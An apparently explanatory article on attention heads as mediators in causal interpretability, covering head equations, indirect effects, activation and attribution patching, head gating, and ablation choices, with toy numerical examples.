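# Attention heads as units of causal analysis in transformer language models

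## What an attention head does and what makes it a causal mediator

An attention head is one of the parallel units in the attention layers of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. At each point in a text, it selects earlier words and copies a transformed version of the information there. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal parts, often experiment on heads by changing one head's output, leaving the rest of the model alone, and measuring how the prediction changes. Heads suit such experiments in some ways but not in others, largely because of how a head computes its output.

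### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes the probability that each token comes next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that a name like "Ralph" is often a single token when a space comes before it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when there is no space.

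The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Each position then has its own running vector, the residual stream, which is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream at the last position into one raw score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total.

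An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix and applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, which gives the activations of its neurons. Each neuron's activation scales one fixed vector, so the neuron can change only how much of that vector is added to the stream. The layer's output is the sum of these scaled vectors (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

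MLP layers process each position separately, so a transformer can use context only through attention. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but nothing that depends on a word further back.

### The equations of one head

Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i as it enters the attention layer. A head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, whose values training sets. The first three produce short vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long:

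qᵢ = xᵢ W_Q,  kⱼ = xⱼ W_K,  vⱼ = xⱼ W_V

The query qᵢ belongs to the position that is doing the reading, and each position j that it could read from has a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The head takes the dot product of the query with every key up to and including its own position, divides by the square root of d_h (the length of these short vectors), and applies a softmax:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d_h) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d_h), with m running over all positions up to i

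The resulting weights are positive and add up to 1. They make up the head's attention pattern. With invented scores of 3, 0 and 0 for three positions, the weights come out at about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so a moderate lead in score becomes near-exclusive attention. The head then averages the values with these weights and uses the output matrix to expand the result to the full width of the stream:

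rᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,  outputᵢ = rᵢ W_O

Textbooks usually present a whole layer at once, and that presentation hides how separate the heads are. In the standard form, which Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, also give, the layer joins the r vectors of all its heads end to end and multiplies the long result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head. For a layer with H heads, and leaving out the position index:

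[r¹ r² … rᴴ] W_O = r¹W_O¹ + r²W_O² + … + rᴴW_Oᴴ

The two sides are equal by the rules of matrix multiplication. The left side runs faster on hardware, but the right side is more useful to an experimenter because each term depends on only one head. A researcher can delete a term or replace it with another vector without touching the other heads in that layer. According to Kadem and Zheng, this modular structure makes systematic causal analysis of heads possible.

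Ferrando and colleagues extend the sum through the whole model, expanding the final logits into one term for the embedding, one for every MLP layer and one for every head, each multiplied by the unembedding matrix. Transformers also normalise the stream before each layer, and the rescaling depends on the whole stream, so the split into terms is linear only if the analyst holds the scale fixed. Contributions that add up also need not have independent effects. Heads in the same layer do not receive one another's output, but a head in the next layer computes its queries, keys and values from a stream that already contains it. The term for one head therefore captures only its direct effect on the logits.

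### Where a head reads and what it writes

The attention score for a pair of positions depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product, W_Q W_Kᵀ, and the head's output depends on W_V and W_O only through theirs. A head therefore has two parts. The QK circuit is the product of the query and key weights, and it determines which positions the head attends to. The OV circuit is the product of the value and output weights, and it determines what the head adds to the residual stream once it has attended somewhere. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this division with a model that has only attention layers. If all its attention patterns are recorded on one run and frozen on a second, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

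Elhage and colleagues observed heads in one-layer models that seem partly specialised for words split into multiple tokens. For example, when the current token is "R", the QK circuit makes the head attend to an earlier " Ralph", and the OV circuit raises the logit of "alph".

The separation also limits what one head can do. Suppose a head in a one-layer model attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the probability of "mind", and attends from "at" back to "keep" and raises the probability of "bay". The OV circuit's output depends on the source token, "keep", and the attending token affects only how strongly that output is weighted. The same head must therefore also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors when they read the weights of their small models.

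### Mediators and the indirect effect

To find out whether an attention head matters to a prediction, researchers have to change the head and see what happens to the prediction. For some years they instead took plots of attention patterns, which are easy to make, as explanations of what a model was doing. Kadem and Zheng recount the problems with this approach. In 2019, Jain and Wallace constructed attention distributions very different from the ones a model had learned and got identical predictions from them. The same year, Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily attended tokens often changed little, while removing lightly attended ones sometimes ruined the output. A large weight aᵢⱼ can have little effect because the OV circuit may have made the vector it multiplies very small, or because later layers may not use the result.

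Causal mediation analysis makes that procedure precise. A mediator is an intermediate variable through which a cause affects an outcome. In an example from Judea Pearl, who formalised the theory, a drug has a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease partly through the aspirin and partly in other ways. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this analysis to language models. The input text corresponds to the drug, the prediction to the patient's health, and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin. Language models have an advantage over patients for this analysis, because researchers can run a model on the same sentence as often as they like but can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

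Vig and colleagues use the prompt "The nurse said that" as an example. The model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" was 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", "she" fell to 2.4% and "he" rose to 31.5%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which is about 92.6 here. For any chosen component, they split this effect into a direct and an indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they change "nurse" to "man" in the text but hold the component at its value for "nurse". To measure the indirect effect, they leave "nurse" in the text and set only the component to its value for "man".

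Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, build a survey of the whole field around the indirect effect. In the notation of the preprint, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), it is

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, m is whatever the researcher measures about the output, and z is the mediator. On a normal run z takes the value z₁. The "do" means that the experimenter intervenes to set z to z₂ and lets the rest of the model run from there. The result is positive when the substitution lowers m. Pearl's definition, as *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) restates it, subtracts in the opposite order, and the published survey uses one order in its equation and the other in its diagram, so anyone comparing results across papers has to check the sign.

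A toy example with invented numbers shows the calculation. The prompt is "The keys to the cabinet", the correct continuation is "are", and the contrasting prompt is "The key to the cabinet". The measure m is the logit difference, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". For simplicity, the final stream has just two coordinates, which are the logits of "are" and "is", in that order.

| Run (all numbers invented) | Head's output | Everything else | Final stream | Logit difference |
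|---|---|---|---|---|
| "keys", untouched | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | (3.5, 0.5) | 3.0 |
| "key", untouched | (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 2.5) | −2.0 |
| "keys", head set to its "key" output | (0, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.0 |
| "keys", head set to zero | (0, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.0 |

Changing the whole prompt moves the logit difference from 3.0 to −2.0, a total effect of 5.0. Changing only the head moves it from 3.0 to 0.0, so the head's indirect effect is 3.0. With "key" in the prompt and the head held at (2, 0), the stream is (2.5, 1.5) and the logit difference is 1.0, so the direct effect is the remaining 2.0.

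If z₂ is zero instead, the indirect effect is 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0. Both answers are correct, but 3.0 measures how much of the contrast between singular and plural passes through the head, while 2.0 measures what the head adds compared with no output. Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of z₂ strongly affects which components look influential.

"Indirect" here means that the input influences the output through the mediator, so the indirect effect includes everything the head does to the output, both straight to the logits and through later layers. The toy model's direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because it has no later layers. This isn't guaranteed in a real model, but Vig and colleagues found that the total effect came close to the sum of the two, which they call surprising in a non-linear model.

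Vig and colleagues tested heads on longer prompts, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming" when "he" replaced "she". In GPT-2 small, intervening on ten heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144. The mediator was each head's attention weights, aᵢⱼ in the equations above, which they replaced while letting the head compute its values from the original text. Their results therefore measure the effect of where heads read, which the QK circuit determines. Replacing a head's whole output vector, as in the toy case, tests the QK and OV circuits together.

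### What else could serve as a mediator

In the formula, z need not be a head. Mueller and colleagues organise their survey by the units that researchers have used as z. They judge each unit by how well it lets a researcher explain a wide range of data with few components, isolate the behaviour of interest, and stay faithful to what the model computes.

A full layer is the coarsest choice of mediator. A model has few layers, so testing them all takes little compute, but everything the model carries forward passes through each one. If a researcher replaces a layer's entire output with its output on another prompt, the model answers the other prompt, and the experiment doesn't locate the computation behind the answer. A submodule, which is the attention or MLP part of one layer, is somewhat narrower.

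Neurons are among the smallest components native to the model. Mueller and colleagues use the word for any single coordinate of an activation vector, which is broader than the MLP neuron described earlier. They object that neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they serve several unrelated functions. In their hypothetical example, a neuron responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. If intervening on it changed the prediction, a researcher could not tell which of the three roles was responsible. Researchers can group neurons into sets, but the number of possible sets doubles with every neuron added, and grouping does not help if the model's concepts do not align with single coordinates.

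Much recent work treats the meaningful unit as a feature, a direction in activation space that represents one property of the input or of the planned output. A direction may be a weighted mixture of many coordinates, and several directions together span a subspace, which can also serve as a mediator. Because there are infinitely many directions, researchers need a learning procedure to propose candidates. A common one is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set. Mueller and colleagues rate such directions as easier to interpret than neurons or heads and better at isolating a single concept. However, the weights that define a direction are not part of the original model, so the learning procedure may introduce something the model does not use. A sparse autoencoder on its own also yields only correlations,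 which researchers still have to check by intervening.

Heads sit between layers and neurons in size, and like both of them they come with the model.

### The case that the survey makes about heads

Mueller and colleagues call heads attractive mediators but conclude that they share the main faults of neurons, which are poor at isolating one behaviour and hard for people to interpret. Five premises support this view, and they differ a good deal in what it would take to confirm them.

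A typical language model has far fewer heads than neurons, so a researcher can intervene on every head in turn and compute an indirect effect for each. How useful this is depends on whether testing heads one at a time is enough, because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of heads, as it does with neurons.

Heads also encode relations among several tokens. A component confined to one position can do this only with information that attention has already delivered. Mueller and colleagues point to heads that specialise in syntax, in co-reference (which noun a pronoun stands for) and in long-range dependencies. They credited heads with "sophisticated multi-token relationships" in their preprint, but in the published version they wrote only that heads "track multi-token relationships". The milder wording is easier to defend, because a head's attention scores compare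 two positions at a time, and the "keep … in bay" errors show how a single head fails when three tokens have to fit together. For a more elaborate relation, earlier layers must already have written the right information into the residual stream, so it is unclear whether the relation belongs to the head that reads it or to several components jointly. Evidence that heads encode multi-token relations would have to come from interventions on a single head that disrupt the relation.

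In their survey, Mueller and colleagues describe the many dimensions of a head's output as a drawback. It follows from the equations that the output has many dimensions, since a head produces a vector r of perhaps 64 or 128 numbers, while a neuron has a single activation. Whether having many dimensions makes a head's function hard to interpret is still an open question, and Mueller and colleagues themselves cite early evidence that some of these dimensions have a meaningful explanation.

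The survey's strongest claim is that heads are "almost always polysemantic", so researchers usually cannot tell what a head does by observing its outputs. The survey cites one work for this claim, by Janiak, cmathw and Heimersheim (2023). Examples of heads with two functions show that such heads exist, but showing that heads are almost always polysemantic would require a broad sample of heads and a rule for deciding when two functions are unrelated. Without such a rule, a head that copies surnames in one text and digits in another could count as polysemantic or as having a single function, copying.

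The last premise is that other heads may compensate when a researcher intervenes on one. In the toy case, suppose that a later head reacted to the substitution by adding 2.5 to the logit difference. The measured indirect effect would drop from 3.0 to 0.5, and the first head would look almost irrelevant although its own contribution had not changed. Mueller and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 that report this kind of compensation, but how often it happens and how strong it is remain open questions. Vig and colleagues, however, found that the sum of the indirect effects of intervening on each head separately never differed by more than 11.3% from the effect of intervening on all heads at once. They took this as a sign that the heads worked mostly independently, but they had replaced only attention weights and tested only for gender bias. Compensation also may not count against heads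 in particular, since Mueller and colleagues expect that other components may do the same and ask for studies of how common it is among MLP layers.

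## The number of heads and the cost of testing them all

Heads, neurons and layers are enumerable, meaning that the architecture supplies a finite list of them and a researcher can test each one without training anything extra. Directions in activation space are not enumerable in this sense, because researchers have to train something to find them. Mueller and colleagues call heads "easily enumerable", but the only advantage heads have over neurons in this respect is that there are fewer of them.

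### Counting heads and neurons

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, for a total of 144. Each layer's MLP has 3,072 neurons, for a total of 36,864. The same multiplication gives the head and neuron counts for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, two open models that Alibaba released in 2025, using the layer sizes in their published configurations.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in all | MLP neurons in all |
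|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 144 | 36,864 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 16 | 448 | 172,032 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 32 | 1,152 | 442,368 |

GPT-2 small has 256 neurons for every head, and both Qwen3 models have 384. Larger models still have a few hundred times fewer heads than neurons to test, but the number of heads grows with model size.

These counts treat a component as one unit across the whole prompt. To find out at which token a component matters, a researcher has to count it separately at each position, so 144 heads on a 20-token prompt become 2,880 units. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count this way in *AtP* and get 2.7 billion neurons for Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

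### Testing every head in turn

To test every head, the researcher first runs the contrasting prompt and stores each head's output, then runs the original prompt to get a baseline. The researcher then reruns the original prompt once per head, each time replacing that head's output with the stored one. Testing N heads therefore takes N + 2 forward passes for each pair of prompts. For 100 pairs, that is 14,600 passes for GPT-2 small and 115,400 for Qwen3-8B, while testing the neurons of Qwen3-8B would take about 44 million. Each pass also takes more compute in a larger model. But as Mueller and colleagues point out, the researcher needs no prior theory of how the model does the task.

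The gender-bias study by Vig and colleagues was an early search of this kind. They took their sentences, such as the one about the nurse and the farmer, from Winobias and Winogender, two datasets that test whether a system resolves pronouns by stereotype. The measure was again a ratio of probabilities, here those of the two continuations. They computed the average indirect effect of swapping the pronoun for each head in five versions of GPT-2, which ranged from 72 to 1,200 heads.

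In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger effects than the rest, and a copy of the model with random weights showed no such pattern. Of the three strongest heads, one attended to the stereotypical candidate ("nurse" in the example), another to the words just after it, and the third to the other candidate. Vig and colleagues found similar concentration in two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet. For BERT and its relatives, which fill in blanks, their result depended on how they scored the continuations.

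Vig and colleagues dropped examples on which swapping the pronoun had a negative total effect, along with the weakest quarter of the positive ones. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of the 160 examples in the main Winobias set and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.25. The map of important heads therefore describes sentences on which the model shows the bias clearly, and the study doesn't establish that the same heads matter as much on the others.

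### Estimating every effect from one gradient

For long prompts or many thousands of examples, even a list of a thousand heads becomes expensive. Attribution patching replaces the separate interventions with an estimate. Write oₕ for a head's output on the original prompt, oₕ′ for its output on the contrasting prompt, and m for the measure. The estimated change in m is

Îₕ = (oₕ′ − oₕ) · ∂m/∂oₕ

The last factor is the gradient, which gives the rate at which m changes with each coordinate of the head's output. A single backward pass, the same computation that training uses, produces the gradients for all components. According to Kramár and colleagues, the full calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components the model has.

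In the toy model of "keys" and "key", the substitution moved the head's output from (2, 0) to (0, 1), a change of (−2, 1). The logit difference is the first coordinate minus the second, so its gradient is (1, −1). The estimate is therefore −2 − 1 = −3, which exactly matches the true drop from 3.0 to 0.0 because the toy model is linear.

A softmax in a real model can be almost flat at the point where the gradient is taken. Suppose that a later head chooses between two positions and the score of the first leads by 10, so that its attention weight is 0.99995. A substitution upstream changes the lead to −2, and the weight falls to 0.12. The true fall is 0.88, but the slope at the starting point is only 0.000045, so the linear estimate is 12 × 0.000045, or about 0.0005. Kramár and colleagues found that this saturation causes the linear estimate to miss many important queries and keys in practice.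 The estimate for a head's output can fail in the same way, because the output feeds the queries and keys of later heads, although it doesn't pass through the head's own softmax.

Kramár and colleagues also found errors from cancellation. If a component raises the measure by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, its true effect is 0.5. An estimate that overstates the second path by 11% gives 0.005, so the component appears to have almost no effect. To reduce the error from the attention softmax, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only from there on, which adds less computation than two forward passes. To reduce the errors from cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer with that layer's gradient set to zero, so that the opposing paths don't always cancel.

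The size of attribution patching's errors depends heavily on the model and the task. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared its estimates with exact patching on 14 model-task pairs. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error, as a share of the full range of true effects, went from 7% for Gemma-2-2B on comparing numbers to 69% for Pythia-410M on recalling facts. They also tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Alice". Attribution patching underestimated one head's effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while exact patching ranked it 7th.

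The usual safeguard is to check the highest estimates by exact patching. This catches heads that the estimate overrates, but checking the top 20 heads in that experiment would have left the one in 27th place untested.

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how the downstream network responds, and add a second-order term that measures how the gradient changes along the substitution. In GPT-2 small on the same task, this cut the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the substitution into five steps cut it to 3%. On Pythia-410M, the single-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, although five steps brought it down to 18%. The correction needs separate backward passes for every head, so computation again grows in proportion to the number of heads. They therefore recommend using a reliability score to choose which heads to correct, but their score contains the same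 second-order term, so this reduces computation mainly in the multi-step version.

Other methods also need little computation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from a different rule for passing credit backward through the layers, and it needs the same three passes. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with RelP. The 0.006 figure is for whole MLP outputs, so it doesn't measure how well attribution patching works on heads.

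Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observe that attribution patching tends to make the same error for a component from one prompt to the next. They measure some prompts exactly, learn each head's typical error, and subtract it from the estimates for other prompts. On heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the error in average effects on a factual-completion task by 75% to 79%. They project that the correction would need up to a few thousand prompts to save more computation than it uses. For a study of a hundred prompts on a model of this size, testing every head exactly is still simpler. It also avoids the objection from Mueller and colleagues that a gradient is not an intervention and does not establish causal dependence.

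### Sets of heads

All of these methods score heads one at a time. That is enough if heads act independently, but two heads that can each do the same job may both look unimportant until a researcher removes them together. Testing sets of heads can reveal this, but the number of sets grows quickly even when a model has few heads. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. At 1,000 tests a second, the pairs take ten seconds and the triples eight minutes. Qwen3-8B has 254 million triples. Testing all 2¹⁴⁴ subsets of GPT-2 small's heads, about 2 × 10⁴³, would take some 7 × 10³² years at the same speed.

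Vig and colleagues used two shortcuts. One was to rank the heads by individual effect and take the top k. The other was a greedy search, which adds at each step the head that most increases the effect of the set so far. Choosing ten heads greedily takes 144 + 143 + … + 135 = 1,395 tests per example, whereas testing every set of ten would take about 767 trillion. This is how they found the ten heads that match the effect of all 144. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so a set that leaves them out can reach the full value sooner, and the match does not show that they do nothing.

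Greedy search has a mathematical guarantee for functions with diminishing returns, where a new member adds less to a large set than to a small one. Vig and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not have diminishing returns. The search can miss two heads that matter only in combination, because neither adds anything when considered alone.

### Causal Head Gating

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) fits a gate for each head instead of testing sets of heads. The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output just before the output matrix, so a gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged and a gate of 0 removes it. Gradient descent adjusts all the gates together to make the correct text more probable, while the model's own weights stay frozen. The method needs a dataset of prompts and answers but no contrasting prompts, and it takes minutes for models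 with billions of parameters.

A gate that ends up near 1 is ambiguous, because the head may be useful or the gate may have had no reason to move. Nam and colleagues resolve this by fitting the gates twice more from a shared starting point. In one fit, a small extra term in the objective nudges every gate towards 1, and in the other it nudges every gate towards 0. Heads that affect the task resist the nudge, and heads that don't affect it follow. With G⁺ and G⁻ for a head's gate in the two fits, the roles are these:

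| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score | Expected effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | Little change |

A head with gates of 0.95 and 0.10, for example, scores 0.10 for facilitation, 0.05 for interference and 0.855 for irrelevance. (Elsewhere in the paper the irrelevance score appears as G⁻ × (1 − G⁺), but that formula gives nearly zero for exactly the heads it should pick out.)

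They applied the method to four of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions. They repeated each fit with ten random seeds. To check the scores, they started from the fitted gates and switched heads off in order of each score. Removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the correct answer, removing irrelevant ones hardly changed it, and removing interfering ones raised it.

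On syntax, 63% of heads scored at least 0.5 for irrelevance and about 26% for facilitation. The common-sense results were similar. On mathematics, 53% of heads were facilitating, about twice the share for syntax, and 39% were irrelevant.

The variation between seeds makes it hard to tell from these percentages which heads matter. On syntax, between 68% and 73% of heads facilitated the task in at least one of the ten fits, depending on the model, but no more than 1.5% did so in all ten. Results for mathematics were more consistent, with 18% to 38% of heads facilitating the task in every fit. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many different sets of heads that each suffice for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Some of the variation could also come from the optimisation reaching different solutions for reasons that have little to do with the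 model. The removal tests are evidence that it isn't all noise, since the scores predicted what happened within the fitted configurations.

They also compared the gates with activation patching in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Heads that patching had identified on tasks such as giving antonyms and completing abstract patterns had higher facilitation scores than other heads. For this comparison, they used each head's highest score over 10 or 20 fits, because a head in one sufficient set may look irrelevant in a fit that found another.

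Nam and colleagues used a variant of the method to look for heads that serve one part of a task. They trained one set of gates to preserve a model's performance when the prompt states the task as an instruction and destroy it when the prompt only gives examples, and another set to do the reverse. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth task was turning singulars into plurals, the gates that preserved learning from examples lowered accuracy from 98% to 92% on prompts with examples and from 98% to 0% on prompts with instructions. The opposite gates completely removed learning from examples, but also lowered accuracy on instructions to 21%. The two abilities seem to rely on partly separate heads, and how separate they are depends on the task.

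Gating trains one number per head, so the result depends on the optimisation as well as on the model, and the method doesn't guarantee that the set of heads it finds is the smallest or the only one. But the units are still the model's own heads, and a researcher can check any set by switching off the heads in it.

### Architectures that blur the count

In GPT-2, every head has its own query, key, value and output weights, so the count is unambiguous. Most large language models now use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form, in which H query heads are divided into G groups. The heads in group j share kⱼ and vⱼ, but each has its own query and its own block of the output matrix. Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads in each of its 36 layers, so a researcher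 could count either 1,152 heads or 288.

The right number depends on the intervention. Each query head still has its own attention pattern and adds its own term to the residual stream, so a researcher can replace any of the 1,152 outputs separately. But four query heads share each of the 288 sets of keys and values, so replacing a key or value vector changes the input to all four. The four heads have different QK and OV circuits, but their QK circuits share a key matrix and their OV circuits share a value matrix. In studies of such models, "heads" usually means query heads.

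Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, extends this sharing. At each position, the layer compresses the residual stream into one short vector and stores only this vector and a small key that carries positional information. Each head then uses its own matrices to expand the vector into keys and values. DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in January 2025, has 61 layers with 128 of these heads each, or 7,808 in total. Each head's output is still a separate term, so researchers can still test every head individually. But an intervention on the stored vector affects all 128 heads in the layer, and the vector doesn't correspond to any smaller group of heads.

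Hybrid models raise a different problem, because some of their heads no longer compute attention as the earlier equations define it. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens and updates it at each token, instead of comparing every token with every earlier one. This takes much less computation on long texts but is worse at retrieving exact details. Most open hybrids use full attention in some layers and a linear form in others, but Tan and colleagues mix the two within a layer. They measured how much each head of a pretrained model contributed to the correct answer on a long-context retrieval task and found that only a few heads in any layer contributed much. In HydraHead, which they built from Qwen3-1.7B, the heads most important for retrieval keep full attention and the rest become linear. With seven linear heads for every full one, HydraHead matched the overall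 performance of a hybrid with three linear layers for every full-attention layer.

A linear head produces an output that a researcher can store and replace, so it is still one of the heads to test with activation patching or gating. But it has no softmax weights aᵢⱼ, so the intervention that Vig and colleagues used, which replaced those weights, has no direct equivalent. In a model with seven linear heads for every softmax head, that method would apply to only one head in eight.

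## What an intervention on a head can establish

Activation patching, attribution patching and gating each give every head a score, and researchers use these scores to support claims of very different strength. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks the claims by strength. The two weakest, which need no intervention, are that a head's output correlates with some property of the text and that a second program can decode the property from that output. The stronger claims, in ascending order, are that intervening on the head has an effect, that the head makes a causal contribution specific to one task, and that it plays a role in a mechanism.

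### What each claim requires

To show that a head matters on a set of prompts, a researcher has to change its output and find that the prediction shifts more than it does when comparable heads are changed. The result holds for those prompts and that kind of change. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats such an effect as an average over a population of interventions that the researcher chose.

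To show that a head matters for one task in particular, researchers also need to run the same intervention on other tasks and find a smaller effect. Otherwise, a head that every prediction depends on will look specialized for whichever task they tested.

A head is sufficient for a behaviour in the weak sense if inserting its output from a prompt where the model succeeds restores the behaviour on a prompt where the model had failed. A set of heads is sufficient in the strong sense if it produces the behaviour while the rest of the model is disabled. An experiment that tests weak sufficiency leaves every other component running, so it can't establish strong sufficiency.

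A claim that a head computes a named function, such as copying a repeated name, has to predict what the head will do on new inputs. Some of those inputs should be ones where the most similar alternative functions would give different outputs. Huang lists activation patching, tests of how the effect depends on the input, and interventions on single directions as evidence that could support such a claim.

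### What to put in the head's place

In the toy model of "The keys to the cabinet", the logit difference is 3.0 without intervention. Zeroing the head changes it by 2.0, and patching the head changes it by 3.0. If half of the researcher's prompts are plural, with a head output of (2, 0), and half are singular, with a head output of (0, 1), mean and resample ablation give another figure.

| Intervention on the plural prompt | Replacement output | Logit difference | Measured effect |
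|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean ablation | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Resample ablation | (2, 0) or (0, 1), at random | 3.0 or 0.0, average 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Activation patching from the singular prompt | (0, 1) | 0.0 | 3.0 |

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero to test what the model would predict if the head added nothing. It needs no second prompt, and *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for interpreting reward models, lists it for cases where no contrasting pair is available. But if a head adds roughly the same vector to every prompt, later layers were trained with that vector present, and removing it may damage predictions that don't depend on the information the head carries. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) also notes that zero typically lies outside the normal range of activations unless training involved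 randomly switching off parts of the network.

Mean ablation shows what the model would predict if the head's output no longer depended on which prompt in the set the model was processing. As Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, mean ablation deletes information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant. On a set of only English sentences, a head that only detects the language will therefore look irrelevant. The average can still be a vector that the head never produces, as (1, 0.5) is in the toy model.

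Resample ablation estimates what the model would predict, on average, if the head had processed another prompt drawn at random from the set. McGrath and colleagues consider it probably the most principled choice because every replacement is an output that the head really produces. They also stress that resample ablation averages the effects of many outputs, whereas mean ablation inserts an average output. The two agree in the table only because the toy model is linear. If a later head added 1.0 to the logit difference whenever the first coordinate of this head's output exceeded 1.5, the untouched logit difference would be 4.0. Mean ablation would still give 1.5, but resample ablation would give 2.0, the average of 4.0 and 0.0.

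Activation patching asks what the model would predict if the head had processed one particular other prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the choice with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that handle the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds components that register the language, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" finds those that select which fact to recall. Ablating a component could disturb any of these. (The names overlap in the literature, and Heimersheim and Nanda use "resample ablation" for patching from a chosen prompt too.)

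A patched output is normal on its own, but the other heads are still processing the original prompt, so the combination of activations may never occur in ordinary text. Resample ablation has the same problem. Heimersheim and Nanda nevertheless recommend patching rather than zero or mean ablation in most situations, partly because patching tends to keep the model closer to its usual activations.

### The direction and the path of a patch

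A patch can run in two directions. In noising, the researcher copies the head's output from the contrasting prompt into the run where the model succeeds and checks whether the behaviour breaks. This tests whether the original output was necessary. In denoising, the researcher copies the head's output from the successful run into the run on the contrasting prompt and checks whether the behaviour returns. This tests whether that output is sufficient in the weak sense.

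Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple cases to show why these tests can disagree. If a later component needs signals from both head A and head B, noising either head breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still wrong. If either signal is enough, denoising either head restores the behaviour, and noising only one doesn't break it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs pairs of inputs with this second pattern, on which every single patch is sufficient but no single ablation shows that a component is necessary. Real models can come close to this pattern when other heads compensate for a missing one.

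Denoising can also miss a head that the behaviour depends on. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination. When the contrasting prompts consist of random words, denoising the neuron restores "Prize", but denoising the head alone does not, because the neuron's input still lacks "Peace". Noising identifies both the head and the neuron.

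All of these interventions let the changed output reach every later component, whereas path patching sends it to only one. For example, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) mean-ablates a group of first-layer heads in a small model and stores the resulting output of one second-layer head. It then runs the model normally, except that it inserts the stored output just before the final readout. Any change in the prediction must therefore come from the first-layer heads' effect on that one head.

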